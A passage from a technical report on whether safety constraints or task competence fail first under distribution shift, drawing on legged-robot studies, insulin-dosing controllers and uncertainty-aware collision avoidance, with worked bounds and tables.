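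This is evidence for the asymmetry claim, because the robot broke the limit while still doing its job about as well as a robot that stayed within the limit. To see how this could happen, suppose a joint can swing 1 radian either way, so that cost begins at 0.75, and the most rewarding gait swings it to 0.74. If the real joint swings to 0.76, the robot incurs a cost on every stride, but its walking speed hardly changes.

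This result has two caveats. The task had an advantage because it came from a library whose developers had already demonstrated transfer to this robot, whereas the joint constraint was new. The joint limit is also soft, with a quarter of the joint's range remaining beyond it, so exceeding it doesn't mean that anything was damaged.

The number of trials matters more for some findings than for others. Chance is unlikely to explain a large violation that appeared with two learning algorithms. The claim that two returns fell by "about as much" is much harder to establish, because a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed with five trained policies per method. The record of no falls also leaves some doubt. If SPiDR's five policies completed ten trials each without falling, the true fall rate could still be as high as about 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a single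 policy with ten successes, it could be as high as 26 percent.

### A cautious method that falls over

The team also tested RAMU, the method of risk-averse estimates from *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on the Go1. RAMU had done well on both return and safety in simulated tests. In those tests, it generated five variants of each movement the agent made, changing each component of the movement by up to 20 percent. It then averaged the five estimates for both reward and cost, giving about 46 percent of the weight to the worst and 6 percent to the best.

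RAMU, a method designed to keep agents safe, lost almost all of its task competence on the real Go1. With default settings, it followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the rest.

Pessimism alone does not explain the falls, because SPiDR is also pessimistic and its policies walked. According to As and colleagues, the main reason is that RAMU trained without domain randomization, which both other methods used. RAMU could be combined with it and might then transfer better, but they did not try this because it went beyond RAMU's official implementation. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much domain randomization contributes to walking than of any conflict between caution and skill.

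Whether the falls were also safety failures depends on how safety is defined. The Go1's cost function covers only joint angles, so a fall does not itself add to the cost. A robot lying still with its legs half bent incurs no cost, while one that flails as it falls may incur a cost on many time steps. The 12 percent figure counts completed trials, so it doesn't show how many of the falls exceeded the joint-angle cost budget. By the formal definition, a fall is a loss of competence, but As and colleagues mention falling on their project page as an example of a violated safety constraint.

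### The same bound for cost and return

SPiDR's penalty comes from a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. In slightly simplified notation,

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_C\, \bar{D}$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the policy's average cost over the randomized simulators. $\bar{D}$ is the model error, which is the distance between the next state in the simulator and in reality, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. When outcomes are random, this is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. $L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the robot's state.

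The proof compares simulation and reality one step at a time. If an action leaves the real robot a distance D from where the simulator would have put it, the expected future cost from there can differ by at most $L_C$ times D. Such an error can occur at every step, but the discount factor γ gives later errors less weight. The weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so even small errors at each step can matter.

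Nothing in this argument depends on the fact that C measures harm. With reward in place of cost, the same steps give

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{sim}} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_J\, \bar{D}$$

where $L_J$ is the corresponding constant for return. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, had already used a bound of this kind for return alone. Their agents learned from recorded data, with a learned model of the world instead of a hand-built simulator, and the method subtracted a penalty for the model's uncertainty from the reward.

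The model error is the same number in both bounds, because the policy, the simulators and the real robot are the same. Rearranging the bounds gives the amount of model error up to which each guarantee holds:

$$\bar{D}_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{d - C_{\text{sim}}}{L_C} \qquad\qquad \bar{D}_{\text{competence}} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{J_{\text{sim}} - \text{floor}}{L_J}$$

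These are the two divisions from the start of the report, with model error as the size of the shift. In an example with γ = 0.99 and both constants equal to 1, the cost budget is 25, the simulated cost is 24, the simulated return is 100 and the return floor is 80. The safety guarantee then stops holding at a model error of about 0.01, and the competence guarantee at about 0.2. The order would reverse only if return were more than 20 times as sensitive to model error as cost. If the simulated cost were 5 instead, both guarantees would stop holding at the same model error.

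So the mathematics does not imply that safety is more fragile than task competence. The two constants vary from case to case, as do the agent's margins below its cost budget and above its return floor. The Go1's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular joint angle, which makes it very sensitive to small errors there, while its walking speed changes smoothly. On the car, return and cost both depend heavily on where the car stops, so they are plausibly about equally sensitive and fail together.

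Both bounds describe the worst case. A real cost can be lower than the simulated one, and the measure whose guarantee stops holding first is not necessarily the one that fails first. The constants are also hard to determine. Yu and colleagues preferred a different version of their bound because the Lipschitz assumption is generally impossible to verify in their setting. On the Go1, the expected future cost has a finite constant only if randomness in the robot's movements smooths out the jump at the threshold.

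### Choosing the size of the penalty

SPiDR guarantees safety only if λ times the disagreement is at least as large as the error term in the bound. Nobody can calculate that term without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a proxy for their error against reality. As and colleagues prove that this works up to a leftover term, which is small only if the real physics is close to the randomized simulators. In their two-action example, all the simulators are identical, so their disagreement is zero however wrong they are. On their conference poster, they call disagreement "a good heuristic", which seems fair.

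The team chose λ partly by testing on the real machines. They first measured the typical size of the disagreement in simulation and picked a range of λ that made the penalty about as large as the cost. They then started with the largest value on the real robot and lowered it until the real cost closely matched the budget. For the car they tried values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough to satisfy the constraint while still reaching the goal. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, and that later runs only recover performance. But an engineer needs to know roughly how good the simulator is to judge what is large enough. This tuning also contributed to SPiDR's good returns, whereas RAMU was run with its default settings.

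A simpler way to create slack is to train with a smaller budget. The team tested training budgets of 7.5 and 0 on the real car. The real cost fell but remained over the limit, and with a budget of zero the training algorithm never settled on a policy that met that budget. This suggests that the car's violations were not just a result of training too close to the limit. A smaller budget requires the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate. SPiDR's slack was more useful because it discouraged the particular movements for which the simulators' predictions differed.

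Lowering λ until the real cost matches the budget recovers return, but uses up the slack on the real robot. If the car's tires then wear down, or someone straps a load to the Go1's back, the tuned policy's cost can rise very little before it exceeds the budget.

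## Legged robots that fall

RAMU's falls on the Go1 were hard to classify, as falls are in general. A fall always involves some loss of task competence because the robot stops walking. Whether it is also a safety failure depends on what the robot lands on. A fall in an empty laboratory is a competence-first failure, but it would be a joint failure if it happened beside a warehouse worker.

Neither case matches the asymmetry claim, which predicts a robot that keeps walking and does harm. But falls also weaken the idea that a robot that loses its competence will stop harmlessly, because a legged robot often needs most of its skill just to stop.

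### Why a walking robot can't simply stop

A machine is statically stable if it stays upright without active control, which requires its center of mass to be above the area enclosed by its feet or wheels. A four-wheeled cart, for example, stays upright even when its battery is dead. A walking biped relies on dynamic stability. Its center of mass repeatedly moves beyond the foot it stands on, so it stays up only if it takes the next step in time.

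Engineers can usually make a factory arm safe by cutting its power. If they cut a humanoid's power, its joints go limp and it falls. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

Locking the joints doesn't reliably help either. Suppose a humanoid is moving forward at speed v, with its center of mass at height h directly above one ankle, when every joint locks. The body now pivots over its toes like a plank. To topple, its center of mass has to pass over the toes, a distance d ahead, and on the way it must rise by about d²/2h. If we treat the mass as a single point, the robot has enough energy to do this when

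$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 > \frac{g\,d^2}{2h}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad v > d\sqrt{g/h}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.9 m and d at 15 cm, the robot topples if it freezes at more than about 0.5 m/s. A load that moves the center of mass 5 cm forward lowers that speed to about 0.33 m/s, so a stop that works on an unloaded robot can fail after a dynamics shift.

China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with one of the drafters. Under the same standards, a humanoid should be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on level ground, which is at least twice the speed at which the robot in this example could safely freeze.

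Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding an external safety controller to an early version of Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid. The robot then fell whenever the controller had trouble communicating with it. Later versions have a category 1 stop, which, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains, keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and only then cuts the power. Agility still didn't consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so the Digits it has deployed work behind barriers.

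Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. When it detects a person, it moves away, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes around a corner. The video doesn't show how often this works, but the idea makes sense physically, because a low posture gives the robot some of the static stability that it lacks on its feet. The robot still has to lower itself under control, and it may fall on the way down if a slippery floor has already upset its balance.

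The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. According to ISO's proposal, the existing rules for driverless trucks exclude these robots, and the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. The public summary of the draft doesn't specify a safe state. The standard may never prescribe a single one, since Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes the aim in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to reach them.

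A study group at the engineering association IEEE reached a similar conclusion, identifying physical stability as the main safety problem for humanoids, MIT Technology Review reported. In its framework, the group asks for stability metrics, test methods and standards for how a robot should behave in a fall, according to The Robot Report. Tests of skill have developed faster. An international standard for testing how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles came out in September 2026, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026).

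### A four-legged robot that learns to ignore its camera

Most legged robots that climb or jump rely on a camera to see the ground ahead, which exposes them to observation shift. Glare, a mirror or a covered lens can make the robot see a step that isn't there. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a 15 kg four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, a fallback. When its depth images look unreliable, the robot ignores the camera and walks using only its joint positions, its joint speeds and its sense of which way is down.

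In the first stage of training, a "teacher" policy learned to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the ground. On ordinary terrain such as slopes and stairs, the simulator hid the map in 40 percent of episodes, so the teacher also learned to walk blind. In the second stage, a "student" policy learned to copy the teacher using depth images, which the simulator corrupted in bursts of up to 5 seconds. During a burst, the student copied the teacher's blind walking and learned to close a gate that blocks all visual information. The gate closes when its score, which runs from 0 to 1, drops below 0.5. It reopens only when the score reaches 0.8, which keeps it from switching rapidly between open and closed.

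Wang and colleagues tested the result in simulation with stronger corruption than in training and compared it with two simpler versions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Terrain | No blind practice | Blind practice, no gate | PROOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Upstairs | 0 | 73 | 95 |
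| Downstairs | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Blind practice raised the average from 0 to about 85 percent, and the gate with its uncertainty estimate added another 14 points. Even a robot that detects bad images perfectly can fall if it has never learned what to do without them.

The robot's reward for following its commanded speed understates these failures. Uphill, the robot failed 21 percent of trials without the gate and 1 percent with it, but its average reward differed by only 4 percent, at 0.76 without the gate and 0.79 with it.

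The team tested six kinds of corruption on the real Go2, on flat ground and on stairs, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s, with five trials of each combination. Of the 180 trials, 7 failed, all on stairs with the robot moving. Five of these failures involved motion blur, which the team produced by blending each depth image with earlier ones. They were half of the ten trials in which the robot moved on stairs with motion blur.

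Blur was not among the corruptions used to train the gate, and it may be especially hard to catch, since a blurred staircase still looks like a staircase. The gate also struggled with unfamiliar corruptions in simulation, where it missed 24 percent of time steps with stripes or oval reflections, compared with 3 percent for familiar kinds of corruption. Its scores still separated good images from bad almost perfectly, but the cutoff of 0.5, which suited the familiar corruptions, was too lenient for the new ones. A stricter cutoff would have caught more of them, but engineers can't tune a cutoff on corruptions they haven't anticipated.

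PROOF's fallback also keeps the robot moving, which is safe only on certain ground. The Go2 learned to walk blind on slopes, stairs and rough floors, where it can feel its way with its feet, but not over gaps, high platforms or narrow beams. The team didn't test those obstacles with corrupted images because a robot can't prepare for a gap it can't see. At the edge of a gap, the better fallback would be to stand still. The Go2 seems able to do that, since it succeeded in all 60 trials with a commanded speed of zero, half of them on stairs, whatever happened to its camera. Inaction is therefore often a safe option for a four-legged robot.

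### A humanoid on soft and uneven ground

HRP-5P, a heavy, life-sized Japanese humanoid, had trouble standing still. In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation to walk without a camera on ground whose softness and height kept changing. They then tested it on a gym mattress, a foam block and uneven blocks, with slack ropes from an overhead crane to catch it if it fell.

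The robot succeeded in 6 of 9 indoor trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 percent. Outdoors, it walked about 25 m along a paved street and 30 m across a lawn without falling.

One of the three failures was a safety stop, in which the robot's control software halted the trial because the ankles were moving too much. The other two happened while the robot was standing on a slope or stepping over obstacles higher than 4 cm. Singh and colleagues add that the policy tends to fail when the robot stands with both feet on an incline. This firsthand observation is useful, but two failures are too few to show that most failures occur while the robot is standing.

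The suggested explanation is that the robot's posture drifts slowly when it stands on a slope, and the policy may not detect such a gradual change. The policy has no memory of earlier sensor readings and was not trained on sloped ground. While walking, the robot can correct itself at every step. If this explanation is right, having this robot stop when conditions look unfamiliar could make a fall more likely.

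The ankle stop is harder to classify. If the limit on ankle motion counts as the safety constraint, safety failed first, because the robot exceeded the limit before the stop ended the walk. The team considered the limit conservative and relaxed it, which amounts to raising the budget. Some limit was clearly worth having, however, because another of their policies, trained on uneven ground of a single fixed softness, appeared to twist the ankles on a flat floor in a way they describe as dangerous.

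The simulated tests come closer to the gradual sweep needed to see when competence fails. Each episode lasted up to 10 seconds and ended early if the robot fell or its limbs collided. The policy had trained on bumps of up to 4 cm.

| Height of bumps | Average time before the episode ended |
|---|---|
| 4 cm | 9.9 s |
| 5 cm | 9.7 s |
| 6 cm | 8.9 s |
| 7 cm | 7.0 s |

With 7 cm bumps, at least 30 percent of the episodes must have ended early, since an episode can lose at most 10 seconds. A second policy, which could also change the rhythm of its steps, lasted 8.5 seconds on the same bumps. The performance of both policies declined gradually. A policy trained only on flat ground was far more sensitive to bumps, lasting an average of 5.6 seconds with 1 cm bumps and 1.35 seconds with 2 cm bumps.

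The type of shift also mattered. On the real robot, a policy trained on hard, uneven ground handled 3.5 cm obstacles in several trials, but on a soft mat it failed within a few steps in all five attempts. None of these tests recorded a separate safety cost, so they show how quickly the robots lost balance but not whether they exceeded a safety limit first.

### How a fall lowers the recorded cost

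Even when researchers record a cost, a fall can distort it. Simulations of walking usually end an episode when the robot falls, because there is little to learn from a fallen robot. In PROOF's simulator, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, unless the body tips past about 86 degrees or presses against something with more than 5 newtons of force, which ends the episode early.

Suppose a robot makes one unsafe contact per 100 steps, such as a knee striking a stair, and records a cost of 10 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. After a distribution shift, it makes unsafe contact at the same rate but falls at step 200, which ends the episode with a cost of 2. The recorded cost has dropped by 80 percent because the episode was shorter. With a fall at step 200, the cost would exceed the original 10 only if the shift raised the rate of unsafe contact more than fivefold.

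The treatment of the fall itself matters even more.

| What happens at step 200 | Recorded cost |
|---|---|
| The robot does not fall | 10 |
| It falls and the episode ends | 2 |
| It falls, the fall counts as one contact, and the episode ends | 3 |
| It falls and the episode continues, with a contact counted at every step on the ground | 802 |

The last three rows describe the same accident. With a budget of 25, the robot either stays well within the budget or exceeds it more than thirtyfold, depending on a line in the simulator's code. The order of failure also changes. If the episode ends at the fall, return collapses while cost stays within budget, so competence appears to fail first. If the episode continues, the robot exceeds its budget 24 steps after hitting the floor, quite possibly before its return for the episode has dropped below any minimum the experimenters set.

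Dividing the number of contacts by the number of steps the robot completed removes part of the distortion. In the example, this correctly gives one contact per 100 steps both before and after the shift, but it doesn't capture the fall, so a study of legged robots needs to count falls separately. The rate also covers only the ground the robot reached. If the robot falls on the first stair, the rate doesn't measure whether it would have hit someone at the top.

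### What the robot lands on, and whether it gets up

The harm a falling robot can do depends heavily on its size. A 15 kg Go2 with its center of mass 30 cm up can release about 45 joules when it drops to the floor, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 45 cm. A 68 kg humanoid with its center of mass at 90 cm can release about 600 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 6 m.

*Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots* reports a warning from Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, that a full-sized humanoid falls with eight times the kinetic energy of a half-sized one, and that a leg that swings into someone on the way down can cause severe injury. If the two robots have the same proportions and materials, the larger one actually falls with sixteen times the energy, because it has eight times the mass and falls twice as far. Brooks was standing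 too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago and hasn't gone near a walking one since.

Falls can also damage the robot itself. *Falling Robots* identifies the joints as most prone to damage because they house the motors, and describes reflexes that make the robot abandon its current task and squat to lower its center of mass. Squatting halfway before impact removes roughly half of the energy. Singh and colleagues limited their training obstacles to 4 cm because they thought training for higher ones might increase the risk of damage to the real robot.

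A fall is harmless when the robot is light, or when it is heavy but nobody and nothing is within reach. Organizers and engineers often take precautions with heavy robots, such as the crane used for HRP-5P and the barriers used for Digit. The humanoid that won the 2026 Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds ran on a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). These arrangements keep a fall from hurting anyone, but a pre-mapped track also removes much of the distribution shift, so a fast time there is weak evidence of how the robot would perform on an unfamiliar street.

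Some robots can now get up after a fall. In *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to plan which parts of its body, including its hands, knees and elbows, should touch the ground or an obstacle next. The real robot stood up and carried on after it failed a jump down from a platform, and again after a perception failure made it fall. When an attempt to stand failed on uneven ground, it kept trying until it succeeded. The human movements it had learned from contained no such recoveries. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a recovery rate. In simulation, without sensor noise or variations in the physics, the policy completed an average of 92.5 percent of its runs on eight mixed obstacle courses, compared with 58.8 percent for an earlier method.

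If a legged robot can get up after a fall, the fall delays the task instead of ending it. A robot that spends 5 seconds getting up during a 60-second course loses about 8 percent of its time, and by most standards it has still done the job. A worker standing next to the robot when it fell would be just as badly hurt, but the robot's return now stays above a reasonable floor. Safety and task competence would have failed together without recovery, but now safety fails first. Better fall recovery could therefore make legged robots fit the asymmetry claim more closely, even if they don't fall more often.

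## Insulin dosing for patients the controller never saw

In diabetes care, a single number often measures both the task and the harm, whereas engineers can count a robot's falls separately from its missed goals. People with diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, or respond to it poorly. Those who inject it try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and their time in range is the share of time they succeed. High glucose mostly causes damage over years, but very low glucose can cause seizures or death within hours.

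Kwon and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom, built a simulator of patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes to study safety generalization. Every five minutes, their agent can recommend a dose of fast-acting insulin, called a bolus, and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Patients with a pump also get a slow background supply of insulin that the agent doesn't control.

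Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food, and the agent can't observe either property directly, so a new patient is a dynamics shift. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the agent has learned to bring a reading of 200 down to 110 with 1.8 units. If a new patient's glucose drops by 75 per unit, the same dose takes it to 65, which is below the target range, so the agent fails at its task and harms the patient with the same action. If it drops by only 30 per unit, the patient ends at 146, still within the range.

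### One patient to learn from

The simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, the researchers trained policies on patient 01 using eight standard algorithms for constrained problems. They then froze the policies and ran them on patients 02 to 10.

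Besides time in range, they report a risk index, the average over time of

$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big]$$

where G is the glucose level in mg/dL. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, reaching nearly 8 at each end of the range.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
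|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range, or two to three hours a day, and their risk index rose by 1.6 to 2.8. PCPO barely changed because it had never learned the task. It was still unsafe, with a risk index of 20, which is what a patient would score if their glucose stayed at about 240 mg/dL all day.

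PCPO's runs also took about 2 seconds of computing time, compared with about 10 for the other algorithms. The simulator ends a run if glucose drops below 10 or exceeds 600, so many of PCPO's runs may have ended early. If so, its percentages exclude what would have happened afterward, much as a simulated robot's cost excludes anything after a fall that ends the episode.

A difference in test length can't explain the gap. The agents trained on single days and the tests lasted seven, but the appendix states that the results for the training patient also cover seven days. Both measures are averages over time, so they don't automatically grow with a longer run as a total would. Dosing errors may still build up faster over a week in a patient the agent didn't train on.

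Training on a single patient probably matters more. Kwon and colleagues did this because data on individual patients is scarce, but it gives an agent no examples of how patients differ. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), a study of simulated tumor treatment, instead trained policies on a broad invented population and then applied them to 32 patients whose parameters came from fitted data. These policies did almost as well as policies trained on a population modelled on those 32 patients. Tumor treatment differs from glucose control, but the result suggests that much of the loss in the diabetes test could come from training on only one patient.

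### When one number measures both the task and the harm

Kwon and colleagues call their result a safety generalization gap, but it doesn't clearly show that safety fails before task competence, because keeping glucose in range is both the agent's task and the condition for safety. The risk index doesn't separate the two either, because it rises whenever glucose moves away from the middle of the range.

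The researchers give a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5 as example targets for the agents. All seven competent algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new patients, which is joint failure. If both measures changed in proportion to the shift, the risk index would miss its target first for all seven. For CPO, this would happen 56 percent of the way through the shift, and time in range would miss its target at 69 percent. Moving the risk target from 5 to 5.5 reverses the order for all seven, so the order is weak evidence about the agents.

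For new patients, the study reports clinical measures instead of return and cost, which would not separate task competence from safety much better. The main part of the reward is the reduction in predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. The cost is 0.35 times a risk score from the same formula. On the training patients, runs with higher returns had more time in range, and runs with lower costs had a lower risk index, as expected from this design.

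Separate rates of low and high glucose are more informative. *Time in range* gives the international consensus targets for most patients: more than 70 percent of the time in range, less than 4 percent below 70 mg/dL, and less than 25 percent above 180 mg/dL. On the new patients, the seven algorithms averaged 12.4 percent low-glucose events and 2.1 percent high-glucose events. In all three types of diabetes, every algorithm met the targets for time in range and high glucose but missed the target for low glucose.

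By these standards the agents performed adequately but endangered their patients. This may not show that safety failed before competence under the shift, because the study reports no low-glucose rates for the training patient, and the agents may have been missing that target before any shift. The seven algorithms left the training patient out of range about 14 percent of the time on average. If lows made up the same share of that time as they did for new patients, the training patient was low about 8 percent of the time, which is twice the limit. This estimate is rough because the event rates and time in range don't add up to 100 percent, and the appendix's averages differ from the main table's by up to 3.7 points.

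A patient can have a high time in range and still have many lows. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reports 87.9 percent of time in range, with less than 10 percent below 70 mg/dL. That 10 percent bound is well over twice the consensus limit.

The cost budget used for training in the diabetes study also allowed low glucose. It was 100 per one-day episode of 288 steps. Under the published formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 64 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of about 91, before any penalties for frequent dosing. The formula also penalizes rising glucose heavily. If it measures the rise per five-minute step, a patient at 200 mg/dL and rising by 5 has the same risk score, 3.4, as one steady at a dangerous 50. Training on this formula therefore encourages aggressive dosing after meals.

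Real patients can show the opposite pattern. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed children with type 1 diabetes. After two years, 42 percent met the target for low glucose, but only 26 percent met the target for time in range. The children and the simulated patients aren't directly comparable, but the gap between these percentages is a reason for studies to report the two targets separately.

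### Why withholding insulin isn't safe

Stopping insulin is not a safe fallback for an insulin controller. *Example*, UMass' tutorial on reinforcement learning for diabetes, explains that people with untreated type 1 diabetes tend to have high glucose, which can seriously harm their health. But too large a dose drives glucose dangerously low, and no one can remove insulin once it is in the body.

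The delay makes stopping even less useful. Insulin from earlier doses keeps working after the controller stops, so the patient has to eat to bring glucose back up. The simulator already rejects any bolus when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, yet the patients still had frequent lows.

Pushing harder against high glucose has its own risks. *Beyond blood glucose targets*, a study of French intensive-care units, found that severe lows were more frequent under tighter glucose targets and were associated with deaths in intensive care. The finding is observational and concerns very sick patients, but it fits the basic problem that a controller can cause harm by letting glucose go too high or by driving it too low.

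In another test, simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, and CPO's average time in range without a shield fell by about 3 points. However, patients with pumps still received background insulin, and the agent could repeat a rejected recommendation five minutes later. The test therefore shows the effect of delaying treatment more than the effect of withholding it.

One would expect competence and safety to fail together in this setting, because an agent that misjudges how a patient responds to insulin will dose badly, and bad dosing itself harms the patient. For competence to fail first, the agent would have to keep glucose in the target range less often while still avoiding dangerous levels, which takes considerable skill.

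### Fixed rules and forecasts

Two kinds of shield are meant to protect new patients without retraining the policy. The rule-based shield imitates safety features of commercial insulin pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it makes the patient eat, typically 15 g of carbohydrate, and blocks insulin. It also blocks a bolus when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a bolus unless a lot of earlier insulin is still active.

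The predictive shield uses a learned model of glucose, which it adapts to each patient from their recent history. It takes the policy's most likely doses, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. If a forecast goes below 80 mg/dL or above an upper limit, the shield makes that action less likely:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)}$$

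Here π is the original policy's probability of action a in state s, and M is zero for acceptable actions and −5, −10 or −15 for risky ones. The smallest penalty, −5, cuts an action's odds about 150-fold. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield stops forecasting and pushes the patient to eat.

The table shows results for new patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, averaged over the seven competent algorithms.

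| Measure | No shield | Rule-based | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 77.6% | 73.3% | 85.7% |
| Low-glucose events | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| High-glucose events | 2.9% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Risk index | 5.7 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Glucose variability | 30.0% | 42.1% | 27.9% |

The rule-based shield often made matters worse by causing glucose to oscillate. It forced a bolus that drove glucose too low, then made the patient eat, which sent glucose back up. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System* gives 36 percent as the limit. Among the 21 combinations of seven algorithms and three types of diabetes, average variability exceeded this limit in 1 without a shield and in 20 with the rule-based shield.

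However, the rule-based shield cut low-glucose events by about two thirds. It is the only option in the table whose averages meet all three consensus targets, for time in range, low glucose and high glucose. It ranks last on both time in range and the risk index because both count the extra highs against it. If safety meant only avoiding lows, the shield would have improved safety but worsened task performance. The oscillation is still a good reason to prefer something better, but the combined scores alone don't show this tradeoff.

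The predictive shield reduced both low and high blood glucose. Its largest gains in time in range were 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, both in type 2 patients with pumps, where CPO reached 95 percent. Elsewhere the gains were smaller, and time in range fell slightly for CUP in type 1 patients. The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. The reductions in both lows and highs fit the idea that a single error, misjudging how the patient will respond, caused much of the task failure and much of the harm.

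Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the predictive shield. If, with probability at least 1 − α, its forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε, and the shield rejects forecasts below 70 + ε, then

$$\Pr\big(\text{glucose stays at or above 70 over the forecast period}\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

for any action that passes the check. The threshold of 80 mg/dL sets ε at 10, about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 in the main accuracy test. On unseen patients, the average error was much larger, from about 8 mg/dL for some groups with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. A forecast low of 85 passes the check, but if the model has overestimated by 30, the child's glucose will actually drop to 55.

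The shield also turns off its forecasts when blood glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small amounts of noise had made it recommend food too often. In that range it relies on the original policy, which was trained on a single patient.

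## A drone and a model car that slow down in unfamiliar places

Unlike an insulin controller, a small robot can do the same task more slowly, so that a mistake does less damage. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built a drone and a model car that slow down when their collision predictions are uncertain. The immediate aim was to keep collisions gentle during training, because a robot that learns from experience to avoid obstacles has to hit a few of them first.

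### From disagreement to speed

The robots rely on a collision predictor, a small neural network that uses a coarse camera image and a planned series of movements to estimate the probability of a collision within the next second or two. At each step, the robot scores a fixed set of plans (190 for the drone, 49 for the car), starts the best one, and then scores the set again.

A single network produces a probability even for an image unlike any in its training data, and the probability alone doesn't show that it is a guess. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained a bootstrap ensemble, a group of networks that each learn from a different random resample of the data, with some examples repeated and others left out. They used 5 networks for the real robots and 50 in simulation. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce.

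Five networks give only a rough measure of disagreement, so the team added dropout, which switches off random units in a network. Running the same image through a network several times, with different units off each time, produces more varied predictions with little extra computation, but dropout alone tends to underestimate uncertainty.

The robot combines all these predictions into one cautious estimate of the collision probability:

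$$P = L(\text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

The designer chooses k. The mean and standard deviation are those of the networks' raw scores, which the logistic function L turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Measuring the spread after applying L would hide much of the disagreement among the networks. For example, scores of −10 and −4 are far apart, but both correspond to probabilities below 2 percent.

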